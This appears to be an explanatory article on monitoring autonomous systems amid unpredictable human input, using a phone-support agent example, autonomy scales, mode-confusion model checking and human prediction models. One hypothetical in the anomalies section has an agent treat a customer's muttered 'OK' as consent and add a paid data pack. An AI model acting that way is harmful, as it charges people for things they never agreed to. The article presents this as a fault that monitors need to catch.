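# How unpredictable human input complicates increasingly autonomous systems and their monitoring

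## What human input, autonomy and anomaly mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and software agents that book travel or repair code. Monitoring such a system means watching its behaviour through logs or sensors and raising an alarm when something seems to have gone wrong. Nearly all autonomous systems work among people, who complicate monitoring by giving instructions, changing their minds and acting on the same things as the machine.

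Suppose a telephone company uses a software agent to answer its support line, and a customer calls because their phone shows no service. The agent can look up the customer's account, change the plan and switch on roaming, but it cannot operate the phone. The customer can turn off airplane mode or take out the SIM card and put it back, but cannot edit the account. This example follows a test for support agents in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the customer with a user simulator, a program that plays the part of the human user. The arrangement is called dual control because both parties can change the shared environment, here the phone service.

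A monitor has to watch the combined system, which is made up of the agent, the customer and anyone else whose actions affect the agent. Suppose the agent's log shows it asking the customer to turn off airplane mode and, a minute later, asking about the SIM card. The first fix may not have helped, or the customer may never have tried it, or may have turned off the wrong thing. The log could look the same in all three cases.

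### Kinds of human input

Human input means anything a person does that changes what the system does. In a support call, the obvious inputs are goals ("get my phone working, but leave my plan alone"), which leave the agent to find the steps, and commands ("switch roaming on"), which name the step. An approval does less than either because it only allows a step the agent has already proposed, such as adding two gigabytes of data for a fee.

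An interruption occurs when a customer says "hang on", hangs up, or demands a human while the agent is in the middle of a task. Its effect depends largely on timing. If the agent has to suspend a line to reset it, an interruption before the suspension does no harm, but one halfway through the reset leaves the customer without service.

Silence is also an input, though it leaves the least trace. A customer who stops answering may be restarting the phone or may have walked away. People also hold back because of the machine itself. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users hesitated to prompt an agent at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

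Bystanders also provide input, but they never address the agent. For example, a child might switch the phone back into airplane mode, or a spouse on the same account might change the plan in a shop during the call. The agent can detect such input only as a change in its surroundings, with no indication of who made it.

### Three scales of autonomy

The level of autonomy is how much the system decides and does before a person must or can step in. Most later scales derive from the ten-step scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the first step, the person does everything. Over the next three, the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives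 the person a limited time to object before going ahead. At higher steps, it acts and reports afterwards, then reports only on request or at its own discretion. At the tenth, it ignores the person.

Silence counts as refusal at the fifth step but as consent at the sixth. If the customer is away from the phone and doesn't reply, a support agent at the sixth step adds the data pack, whereas at the fifth it would do nothing.

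Road vehicles have their own scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) and differ mainly in who watches the road and who takes over when something fails. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises and watches for hazards. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may stop supervising but must respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 system is still limited to certain conditions but handles its own failures, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop if nobody responds. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever an ordinary skilled driver could.

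These levels record a design intention. The manufacturer assigns them, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a level. Someone asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. This is a serious limitation for anyone monitoring the car, because the level describes what people should do, and much of the trouble starts when they do something else. SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands. They do, but the word only needs to mean that a system chooses its own steps, which it can do while following orders.

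For software agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the role left to the user, meaning whoever made the original request. On the support line that is the customer, and the levels would look roughly like this:

| Role of the customer | What the agent does | What the customer can put in |
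|---|---|---|
| Operator (Level 1) | Suggests checks, and acts only on request | Every decision |
| Collaborator (Level 2) | Works on the account while the customer works on the phone | Changes to the plan of repair, or a takeover of any step |
| Consultant (Level 3) | Plans and leads the repair, asking for preferences | Advice, corrections, a pause |
| Approver (Level 4) | Everything except consequential steps and steps where it gets stuck | A yes or no, a missing password |
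| Observer (Level 5) | Everything | The off-switch |

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, adopts this scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, included only products at Level 2 or above. It needed a cut-off of this kind because researchers still share no definition of "agent". Its use of the scale is not quite independent support, since Feng also worked on the scale.

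The scale covers only the inputs that designers have provided for, which leaves a gap that matters for monitoring. In Feng and colleagues' worked example, the user shares a computer with the agent and can therefore change the agent's surroundings by renaming a file, even at Level 5. The phone customer can likewise pull out the SIM card at any level.

An agent's level of autonomy is also awkward to measure. Feng and colleagues propose to run the agent without help, add more help in each round until it passes a success threshold, and set the level by how much help it needed. An agent that could work alone, but whose developers had told it to consult the customer at every step, might be rated Level 5. The procedure seems to measure capability, which they otherwise carefully distinguish from autonomy.

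A single number for autonomy leaves out a good deal. The online robotics text *Autonomy levels* explains that the ALFUS model (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) scores the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the mission and independence from humans separately. A support agent that closes most calls without staff, but only ever restores lost service, would score high on independence and low on mission complexity. The same text describes a related model in which a machine that works unaided and fails its mission gets the same level as one that succeeds, so a high level is not evidence of competence.

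One more definition brings people in as a source of uncertainty. According to Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and under a set of uncertainties. It must achieve all the goals in the presence of all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. The level is then a product:

level of autonomy = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

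Antsaklis lists pedestrians who cross unexpectedly and other cars that change lanes without warning among a car's uncertainties. The support customer fits this scheme badly because the customer is both a source of uncertainty and a source of help. The customer's forgetfulness is an uncertainty, and an agent that overcomes it earns a higher level of autonomy. But the customer also handles the SIM card, which counts as outside help and lowers the level. This conflict disappears if the agent and the customer are treated as one system, which is a good reason to monitor them together.

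### Unpredictable people, non-deterministic machines and complexity

Unpredictability is how uncertain an observer remains about a person's next input or action, given what the observer knows. It therefore depends on the observer as well as the person. On a support line, for example, staff who can see a network outage on a map have a fair idea why people in the affected district are calling, while an agent with only a greeting to go on does not.

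A non-deterministic machine can respond differently to identical input. Programs built on language models often do, because they pick their words partly by chance. Reducing this randomness does not always make their responses consistent. Barres and colleagues set the randomness of both the agent and the simulated customer to zero, and some tasks still succeeded on one run and failed on another.

A fully deterministic machine can look erratic if its callers behave erratically. A telephone menu follows fixed rules, yet a thousand callers pressing different keys will leave hundreds of different paths in its log. Replaying the same key presses shows that the variation came from the callers, because the menu will respond exactly as before. Replay works less well on a conversational agent, because once one of its replies differs from the original, the customer's recorded answers no longer fit the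 conversation.

Complexity means how many distinct behaviours the combined system can produce and how strongly its parts depend on one another. A customer who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin is as unpredictable as such an answer allows, but adds only two branches to the call. Roaming can add complexity without involving any chance, if a change on the account has no effect until the phone's own setting matches it. More information about customers makes them less unpredictable, but reducing randomness inside the machine requires changing the machine. Complexity falls only when someone removes options or makes the parts less dependent on one another.

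### Anomalies and faults

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what the monitor treats as normal in the circumstances, whether or not it does any harm. A fault is behaviour that is wrong. For example, a customer who is about to take five relatives abroad asks the agent to enable roaming on six lines in one call. This is an anomaly because no earlier call looks like it, but nothing is wrong with it. Another customer, half listening, mutters "OK" at something on the phone's screen, and the agent treats this as consent and adds a paid data pack. The charge is a fault because the customer did not mean to agree to it. It is not an anomaly, because the log shows a proposal, a yes and a charge, just like thousands of proper sales, and does not record what the customer meant.

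To find anomalies, a monitor needs a baseline, which describes normal behaviour. The residual is the difference between what happened and what the baseline predicts. If the baseline predicts one account change per call and the agent makes six, the residual is five. An alarm that sounds whenever the residual exceeds three would flag the family holiday but miss the unwanted data pack.

Two rates measure how well an alarm works. The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that raise one. If 20 of 1,000 calls contain a fault and the alarm sounds on 15 of them, the detection rate is 75%. If it also sounds on 49 of the 980 fault-free calls, the false alarm rate is 5%. Both rates can change because of drift, which is a gradual change in normal behaviour after someone has set the baseline. For example, customers might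 learn to check airplane mode before they call, so the short, easy calls disappear and long calls are no longer unusual.

### A claim in two parts

The common worry about people and autonomous machines contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that human input and rising autonomy together widen the range of behaviour the combined system produces. The second is that this wider range makes faults harder to recognise. Both are more modest than the claim of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can accurately monitor advanced AI for new capabilities before they appear.

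The range of behaviour may not widen. As the customer goes from operator to observer, the inputs the design allows shrink from every decision to a single switch, which ought to make behaviour more uniform. The range could still widen, because each remaining input can trigger more actions. An operator who says "Fix my phone" gets a suggestion, whereas an observer gets a series of account changes that nobody checks along the way. A test could give the same repairs to customers who follow a script and customers who act freely, at low and high levels of autonomy, and count the distinct sequences of actions. It would count against the claim that the range widens if free customers produced no more sequences than scripted ones, or if the number did not rise with autonomy.

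Whether autonomy makes a system's behavior more varied may depend on whether one looks at actions or outcomes. Cruise control, an example that Antsaklis uses, holds a car's speed roughly constant over hills and through gusts of wind by varying how hard the engine works. Similarly, a good support agent might end nearly every call with a working phone, but take different steps to get there. Outcomes would then become more uniform while actions became more varied, and monitoring outcomes alone would become easier. Design can also reduce variation. Barres and colleagues credit a fixed set of phone controls with making their simulated customers more predictable.

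One could test whether a wider range of calls makes faults harder to detect by planting the same faults in a varied set and a uniform set, holding the false alarm rate at, say, 5% in both, and comparing detection rates. The claim would fail if the alarm caught as many faults among the varied calls. It probably does fail for some faults. A charge without the customer's recorded agreement breaks a fixed rule, and a program can check for that however strange the rest of the call was. Customers also notice errors themselves. The one with the unwanted data pack may well call back to complain, which would be further human input.

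## Mapping where human input enters and what it multiplies

Before anyone can monitor a combined system, someone has to decide what belongs to it. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides such systems into agents, which observe and act, and objects, which only change state. The changes an agent triggers are controllable for that agent, and all others are uncontrollable. On the support line, the software and the customer are agents, while the phone and the account are objects. The software can switch on roaming, so that change is controllable for it, but turning off airplane mode is uncontrollable even if the software has just asked the customer to do it.

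A workable rule is to start with the objects that decide whether the task has succeeded, and include everyone who can change them. This includes the spouse who alters the plan in a shop, the child who plays with the phone and the engineer who takes down a mast for repairs, so the list needs a limit. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, borrows a test from physiology, in which an organ is separable if the body survives while someone removes it, works on it and puts it back. Boy gives air traffic as an example of wrongly separating systems, because companies long designed aircraft and ground systems in isolation although pilots and controllers depend on each other. The mast is separable if an outage notice contains all the information about the engineer that monitoring requires. The phone is not separable, because judging the agent's next step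 requires knowing the phone's state.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives a procedure for listing the points where people and machines affect each other. The analyst draws the task as a diagram with a lane for each party and marks every arrow that crosses between lanes. For each crossing, the analyst takes a set of general failure types ("the output is unstable", "the person uses it for something else"), makes them specific to the application, and traces their causes and effects.

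Applied strictly, the procedure misses some human input. It looks for arrows between something a person does and something the machine does, and the child with the phone never addresses the machine. Giving the phone and the account their own lanes solves this. For the support line, the list then looks something like this:

| Where the input enters | Example | What the agent's log shows |
|---|---|---|
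| The conversation | "There's still no signal" | The words, but not whether they are true |
| A request for approval | "Yes" to a data pack | A yes |
| The phone | Someone turns airplane mode back on | Nothing, unless the customer mentions it |
| The account, by another route | A spouse changes the plan in a shop | A different plan |
| The call itself | The customer hangs up | The end of the call |
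| The agent's instructions | A manager rewrites the refund policy | Nothing at the time, then different behaviour in later calls |

The manager in the last row is easy to forget because they never take part in a call. One edit by the manager can change thousands of calls at once, whereas a confused customer usually affects only one.

### Counting the possible sequences

The telephone test by Barres and colleagues gives the agent 13 tools and the simulated customer 30, where a tool is a single operation such as looking up a bill or switching off airplane mode. If only the agent acts, and it takes five steps with a free choice of tool at each, the number of possible sequences is

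13⁵ = 371,293.

If any of the customer's tools can also come up at any step, there are 43 choices each time:

43⁵ = 147,008,443.

That is about 396 times as many. The ratio grows with the length of the sequence, because each step multiplies it by 43/13, or about 3.3. Over ten steps it is roughly 157,000. This is one way autonomy could widen the range of behaviour, because an agent that works for longer between checks leaves more steps at which somebody else can act.

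The count leaves out arguments, the details that go with each operation. If just one of the 43 tools accepted ten different amounts of data, it would act like ten tools, and the total would rise to 52⁵, or about 380 million. The count also leaves out messages, which have no useful upper limit, and timing, so five actions in one minute count as the same sequence as those five spread over an hour.

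It also overstates the problem, probably by more. If the agent and the customer took strict turns, with the agent going first, there would be 13 × 30 × 13 × 30 × 13 = 1,977,300 sequences, only about five times as many as for the agent alone. Most of the 147 million would never occur, since few customers check the signal, restart the phone and check the signal again for no reason. Many sequences also leave the phone in the same state. A phone with ten on/off settings has only 1,024 possible combinations, however often the customer changes them. So the factor of 396 measures how much the customer's tools increase the number of possible sequences, and is a poor guide to how much they increase the variety in real calls.

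### How a few inputs lead to many behaviours

The simplest mechanism is that the same input can mean different things in different modes. A mode is a state in which a machine interprets input according to a particular set of rules. "Yes" means one thing when the agent has asked whether the signal is back and another when it has offered to sell a data pack. If the customer answers the first question after the agent has moved on to the offer, the customer buys a data pack without meaning to.

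*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in flight simulators. A captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and dialled in that height, which armed "altitude capture", the function that makes the autopilot stop climbing at the chosen height. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet per minute. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how fast the plane went up. Now it cancelled the levelling off, and nothing remained to stop the climb. The plane went through 5,000 feet, the captain remarked "Oops, it didn't arm", and the plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he or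 she intervened.

The case also shows why order matters. If the captain had turned the wheel just before the autopilot changed mode, instead of after, the plane would have levelled off at 5,000 feet. Five different events can occur in 120 orders, though many of these lead to the same result. For example, topping up data and turning off airplane mode work in either order. But suppose a phone reads its account settings only when it restarts. If the agent corrects the account and the customer then restarts the phone, service returns. If the customer restarts it first, the phone keeps the old settings, even though both people did what the repair required.

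Bad orders are more likely when the person and the machine work at different speeds. Larwood and colleagues describe the two as loops that each observe, interpret the situation, decide and act, possibly at very different rates. If an agent completes a step every two seconds and the customer takes thirty to reply, the agent may be fifteen steps past the situation the reply addresses. Aircraft contain several such loops. Boy lists the autopilot's basic control at about 500 milliseconds, guidance at 15 seconds, navigation at one minute and air traffic management at ten minutes. The innermost loop could respond about 1,200 times while the outermost responds once. An agent could avoid this problem by waiting for each answer before doing anything else, but it would lose much of the benefit of autonomy.

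Finally, each side can adapt to the other. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical air traffic controller whose software recommends landing sequences. Small changes in the data make the recommendation change frequently, and the controller can't understand it in time. After this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations or start accepting them without understanding them. On the support line, an agent that asks for approval of every trivial step could teach regular callers to say yes before it finishes the question. The company might then take the high approval rate as a sign of trust and bundle several steps into each request. Each yes would then cover more steps, and callers would have even less reason to listen. As behavior shifts in this way, a baseline measured earlier becomes misleading.

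The evidence for adaptation here is much weaker than the evidence for modes and order, which a crew demonstrated in a simulator. Larwood and colleagues measured nothing and made up their example to show the method. Their suggestion to watch operators for unusual patterns of acceptance seems sensible, but they did not test it.

### Searching for mode confusion

The captain's mistake was mode confusion, in which a person believes that a machine is in a different mode from the one it is in. Testing with pilots can find such cases only in the sequences of events that happen to come up. Rushby's alternative is model checking, in which a computer checks all possible sequences.

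The method needs two simplified descriptions. One covers the autopilot and contains only its current climbing mode, which has four possible values, and whether altitude capture is armed. The other is a mental model, a description of what a pilot might reasonably believe. In this case the pilot believes that capture stays on until the plane reaches the chosen height, unless the pilot turns it off. The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

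pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is levelling off)

A program then tries every possible order of events and checks the condition after each event. The events are the pilot's button presses, the plane coming near the chosen height and the plane reaching it. Rushby doesn't try to predict the pilot, who can press any button at any time. This makes the method useful when people are unpredictable, because it covers every permitted input, however unlikely.

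The program found the captain's problem in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms capture, the plane comes near the height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb. Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same incident by hand, had proposed a repair that kept capture armed until the plane levelled off. When Rushby ran the search on the repaired design, he found another mismatch, in which telling the autopilot to hold its present height disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. Undoing that part of the repair exposed a third, which involved pressing the capture button again while the plane was levelling off. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch. The sequences counted earlier ran into the millions, but however long the pilot keeps pressing buttons, this model can only be in one of those seven states.

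Allowing events in any order produces some impossible sequences. In Rushby's model, for example, the plane can reach its target altitude before coming near it. Including these sequences is safe, at least when checking that something bad never happens, because if there is no mismatch among all the sequences, there is none among the possible ones. But it can also turn up mismatches that could never occur, which an analyst has to rule out by adding detail to the model.

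Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief. This caused many mismatches. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but the two descriptions agreed after each one, which is when a wrong belief would matter. A monitor on the support line could similarly compare what the agent has told the customer with the actual state of the account, and give priority to cases where the customer acts while the two differ.

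*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews other researchers' variations on this method. Degani, Heymann and others compared diagrams of an autopilot, a cruise control and an automatic landing system with diagrams of the operator's model of each. Degani and Heymann also worked in the opposite direction. They started with the full machine, marked which states the operator must be able to tell apart, and merged the others as far as possible without creating inconsistencies. The result specifies a display that leaves out needless detail but still lets the operator follow what the machine is doing.

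One case in the review is Bredereke's examination of call waiting, which lets a person put one caller on hold to speak to another. Some phones don't let users put emergency calls on hold. Suppose Alice is talking to Bob, who needs help. She puts him on hold and calls the emergency number, then tries to switch back to pass on the instructions. She can't, because that would put the emergency call on hold, even though each rule makes sense alone and no part of the phone has broken.

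It is hard to say how much this method would catch in practice. Rushby started from a known problem and admits to having no idea whether the model matches the real autopilot. The analyst also has to guess the mental model. Bolton and colleagues cite Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete and unstable, and they warn that an invalid model can produce problems that don't exist and miss real ones. Larger systems run into the "state explosion" problem, in which the combinations outgrow the available memory and time. On the support line, model checking looks practical for phone and account settings and for rules about when the agent may charge money, but much less so for the conversation, where nobody can list the permitted inputs in advance.

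### What variety demands of a monitor

In the 1950s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby proposed a general limit on control, called the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct states something can take, often on a logarithmic scale. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, derives the law from a simple observation. If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ, so at least one of them will be wrong. To block every disturbance, the regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In logarithmic form:

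V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is buffering, the variety that disappears without any response. Suppose there are twelve causes of lost service, each needing a different repair, and the agent can carry out only four repairs. Without buffering, at least 12/4 = 3 kinds of outcome remain, and at most one of them is desired. Buffering, such as some phones reconnecting on their own, makes the agent's job easier.

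The law of requisite variety doesn't imply that a monitor must be as complex as the combined system it watches. An alarm has only two outputs, and it can ignore any difference that doesn't affect which one is right. The check for a recorded yes before each charge works this way. The law is also weaker than its usual slogan, "only variety can destroy variety". Principia Cybernetica Web gives the counterexample of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using just two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

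The more serious limit for a monitor is information. In another version of the law given by Principia Cybernetica Web, the amount of appropriate selection possible depends on how much information is available. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove. A monitor's correction channel is the log, and the muttered "OK" that bought a data pack left the same entries there as real consent. Any alarm based on the log must therefore treat the two alike, and will either miss the muttered "OK" or wrongly flag real consent. A better detector using the same log won't help, but a recording of the call might, or having the agent ask, "Do you want to pay for this?"

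The list of entry points is more useful to a monitor than the count of sequences. If the log shows nothing for a row, the monitor cannot respond to the difference that row describes until someone adds a source of information.

### People as a source of stability

In Ashby's terms, people belong at least as much to V(R), the regulator's range of responses, as to the sources of trouble described so far, because they can respond in ways that nobody built into the machine. The captain who cancelled the levelling off also noticed the problem and stopped the climb. A support customer who hears the agent read out the wrong number will usually object, and one who can't find a setting may ask a neighbour.

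Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, observes that safety engineering usually depends on a human operator as the last resort, as with today's autopilots. Boy similarly notes that detailed air traffic plans run smoothly while the rules apply, but unexpected situations need flexibility from the people managing them. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, argues for adaptive control, in which the machine adjusts to changing conditions, to compensate for the lost human intervention when designers remove people.

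This is a good objection to any plan that counts less human input as an automatic gain. It doesn't show that people remove more variation than they add, which none of these works measures. In the simulator case, the rescue came late, about 500 feet above the cleared altitude. Rescues also make monitoring harder because they often depart from normal procedure. An alarm that goes off at every departure will also go off when someone is fixing a problem, and a manager who responds by discouraging departures could make the system less safe.

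### Most software failures need only a few factors

Research on ordinary software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a different reason for optimism. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they studied across several kinds of software. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that medical device failures needed one to four interacting variables, and that the number never exceeded six across thousands of failure reports. In his slides, Kuhn (2012) calls this pattern the "interaction rule", under which one or two factors trigger most failures and progressively fewer failures need three or more. He adds that more empirical work is needed.

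If this held for support calls, the number of possible sequences would matter far less. Testers could cover every pair of tools, in every pair of positions, with 43² = 1,849 well-chosen five-step sequences. Covering every combination of three would take 43³ = 79,507, which is many to simulate but only about one in 1,850 of the total. Testing pairs alone is not enough, though, because Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that earlier investigations found it could detect anywhere from 50 to 97 percent of faults.

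Testing all the small combinations is as good as testing everything only if the variables have a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. What a customer types or says fails the first condition, and the second may not hold either, since much of this section has been about the order of events. The three mismatches in Rushby's example took only three, two and three events to produce, but this is weak reassurance about larger systems, because long sequences could hardly have been necessary in a model with so few states.

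A short list of dangerous combinations helps only if it includes the relevant factor, and it may omit one such as the child with the phone. IEEE Computer Society (2019) points out that new bugs typically appear when software moves to a new environment, and that an autonomous system's environment is in some sense always new. The article recommends measuring how much of the range of real conditions the tests have covered.

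A monitor could similarly record which pairs of consecutive actions it has seen and flag new ones. With 43 tools, there are only 1,849 such pairs. In Rushby's model, however, this would probably miss the captain's error. Arming capture and then coming near the chosen height happens on a normal climb. Coming near a height and then selecting a rate of climb is harmless if capture was never armed. The plane flies through its assigned height only when all three events happen in that order.

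## Estimating how predictable the people are

To estimate how likely each action is, a monitor needs a model of the people as well as a list of the places where they can act on the system. It also needs a measure of how much of their behavior the model leaves unexplained.

### Steering and the remnant

Steering is one of the most predictable things people do. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) reviews three decades of experiments on it. In the basic experiment, a pilot watches a screen that shows only the error, the gap between where a simulated vehicle is and where it should be. The target moves in a way that looks random, and the pilot uses a small stick to keep the error near zero.

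When the stick controlled the vehicle's speed, one professional instructor's stick movements were almost a copy of the error, scaled and delayed by 0.14 seconds. When it controlled acceleration, the same pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. A model of the pilot alone would therefore need a different formula for each vehicle. But for four of the six types of vehicle tested, the pilot and vehicle together followed a single formula, which McRuer and Krendel call the crossover model:

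Yp(jω) × Yc(jω) = ωc × e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here ω is the frequency of a signal, or how fast it swings back and forth, in radians per second. Yp and Yc describe how the pilot and the vehicle change the size and timing of a signal at that frequency. The pilot's delay is τ, and j is the square root of −1, used to represent the timing. Dividing by jω makes the pilot and vehicle together respond strongly to slow errors and weakly to fast ones. The pair corrects errors well below the crossover frequency, ωc, and can do little about errors well above it.

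The model predicts how well someone will steer. If the target's movements are spread evenly over all frequencies up to ωi, then approximately

(mean squared error) / (mean squared target movement) = (1/3) × (ωi/ωc)²

If ωi is 1 radian per second and ωc is 4, the ratio is about 0.02, so the typical error is about 14% of the typical target movement. McRuer and Krendel report that this rule works remarkably well for many practical systems, although it leaves out the pilot's own noise.

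They call that noise the remnant. It is the part of the stick movement that remains after subtracting what the formula explains, and its size gives a direct measure of unpredictability:

share explained = 1 − (mean squared remnant) / (mean squared stick movement)

Sources differ on what the remnant consists of. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) treats it as a way to account for nonlinear effects, such as a pilot ignoring very small errors. McRuer and Krendel think most of it comes from random changes in the pilot's delay and strength of response. Their evidence is that the remnant spreads smoothly over all frequencies, whereas a fixed nonlinear habit would produce spikes at particular ones. The remnant also grows when the vehicle forces the pilot to anticipate, so a badly designed vehicle can make its pilot less predictable.

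The variation between pilots, and in one pilot over time, is only partly random. McRuer and Krendel trace much of it to the task, the surroundings, the instructions and the pilot's own state, including training and fatigue.

The crossover model fits a driver holding a lane, but it needs steady conditions. The vehicle must not change, the person must keep trying to reduce the error, and the target must look random, because people who spot a pattern start to anticipate it. McRuer and Krendel also say that meaningful measurements take at least 5 to 10 seconds, which rules out measuring the first moments of an emergency. The support customer meets almost none of these conditions. The customer has no error on a screen to reduce, chooses among separate actions, and can change goals halfway through the call.

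### Choosing among actions

For separate actions, many researchers use a noisily rational model, in which people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes choose something worse. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write it as

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, Q(a) is the value of that action to the person, and the sum runs over every action b the person could take. The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

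Suppose the support agent asks a customer to restart the phone. To a customer who wants the phone repaired, restarting it has a value of 2, asking why has a value of 1 and refusing has a value of 0. At β = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of a restart is 7.39/11.11, or 67%. Entropy then measures the uncertainty of the whole forecast:

H = −Σ P(a) × log₂ P(a)

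The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| β | Restarts | Asks why | Refuses | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.30 bits |

These figures depend on the values someone has assigned. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so a β of 3 in one model can't be compared with a β of 3 in another. The analyst also has to list the possible actions, which is easy for a request to restart a phone but much harder for "How can I help?" Sorting the replies into a few types, such as fault reports, billing questions and complaints, makes the forecast manageable but discards differences within each type that might affect what the agent does.

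### Randomness, hidden goals and deliberate surprise

Two customers can look equally unpredictable for different reasons. Suppose half of all callers want a repair and the other half have already decided to cancel their contract. For those who want to cancel, refusing to restart has a value of 2, asking why 1 and restarting 0. Every caller has a β of 3, so anyone who knew a caller's goal would face only 0.30 bits of uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know the goal has to average the two forecasts, which gives 48% for restarting, 5% for asking why and 48% for refusing, or 1.23 bits of uncertainty.

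That is almost the same as the 1.20 bits for a customer with a known goal and a β of 1, but here the agent can reduce the uncertainty by asking about the goal. A truthful answer to "Do you want a repair, or do you want to cancel?" lowers it by 0.93 bits. The same question would not reduce the uncertainty about the customer with a β of 1, because the agent already knows that customer's goal. It is therefore worth checking how much of the uncertainty comes from missing information before concluding that people are erratic.

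A machine's latest action is often the most useful information for predicting what a person will do next. Ray, Phoha and Sarkar (2013), in *Behavior Prediction for Decision and Control in Cognitive Autonomous Systems*, propose measuring the dependence between a person's actions and a machine's by how much observing one sequence reduces the entropy of the next step in the other. If a customer's next action has 3 bits of uncertainty given only the customer's earlier actions, and 1 bit given the agent's latest request as well, the dependence is 2 bits. A monitor that watched only the customer would overstate how unpredictable the customer is.

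Ray and colleagues also propose modelling human thinking with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, because people's judgements often break the standard rules of probability. They tested neither the quantum model nor the entropy measure. However, the entropy measure doesn't depend on the quantum model, and a company could calculate it from ordinary call logs.

A person who is trying to surprise an observer poses a different problem because they take the observer's forecast into account. If the observer gains by guessing right and the person gains when the observer guesses wrong, the person's safest choice is to pick one of the three actions at random, with equal probability. The uncertainty is then 1.58 bits, and no amount of history will reduce it. But a fraudster on the support line would more likely behave like an ordinary customer until asking for a refund. Average predictability is then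 misleading because the fraudster chooses the rare case on purpose. Against such a person, Rushby's approach of covering every permitted input is better than estimating which inputs are likely.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A forecast based on a β of 3 becomes dangerous if the person starts doing something the model doesn't cover. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by treating β as a measure of confidence in the model instead of a measure of how rational the person is. Their robot starts with a range of possible values of β and updates its belief in each one after every action it observes:

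new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed action, given β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the support agent used this rule and initially assigned equal probability to β = 1 and β = 3. It would predict a restart with 81% probability. If the customer refuses, the agent's probability for β = 1 rises from 50% to 97%, because a refusal has a 9% chance at β = 1 but only a 0.2% chance at β = 3. The predicted probability of a restart if the agent asks again drops to 67%. A restart, the expected action, would only have raised the probability of β = 3 from 50% to 59%, so the agent loses confidence in the customer's predictability faster than it gains it.

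Fisac and colleagues applied the rule to a quadcopter flying in a room where someone is walking. The value of a step depends on the distance walked, so a step straight towards the person's goal scores highest. With a high β, the forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal, while a low β means the person might go in any direction. At a low β, someone walking at one metre per second could be anywhere within two metres after two seconds. The quadcopter keeps track of about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so it can regain confidence. It can also track several possible goals, which lets it distinguish uncertainty about the person's goal from uncertainty about the whole model.

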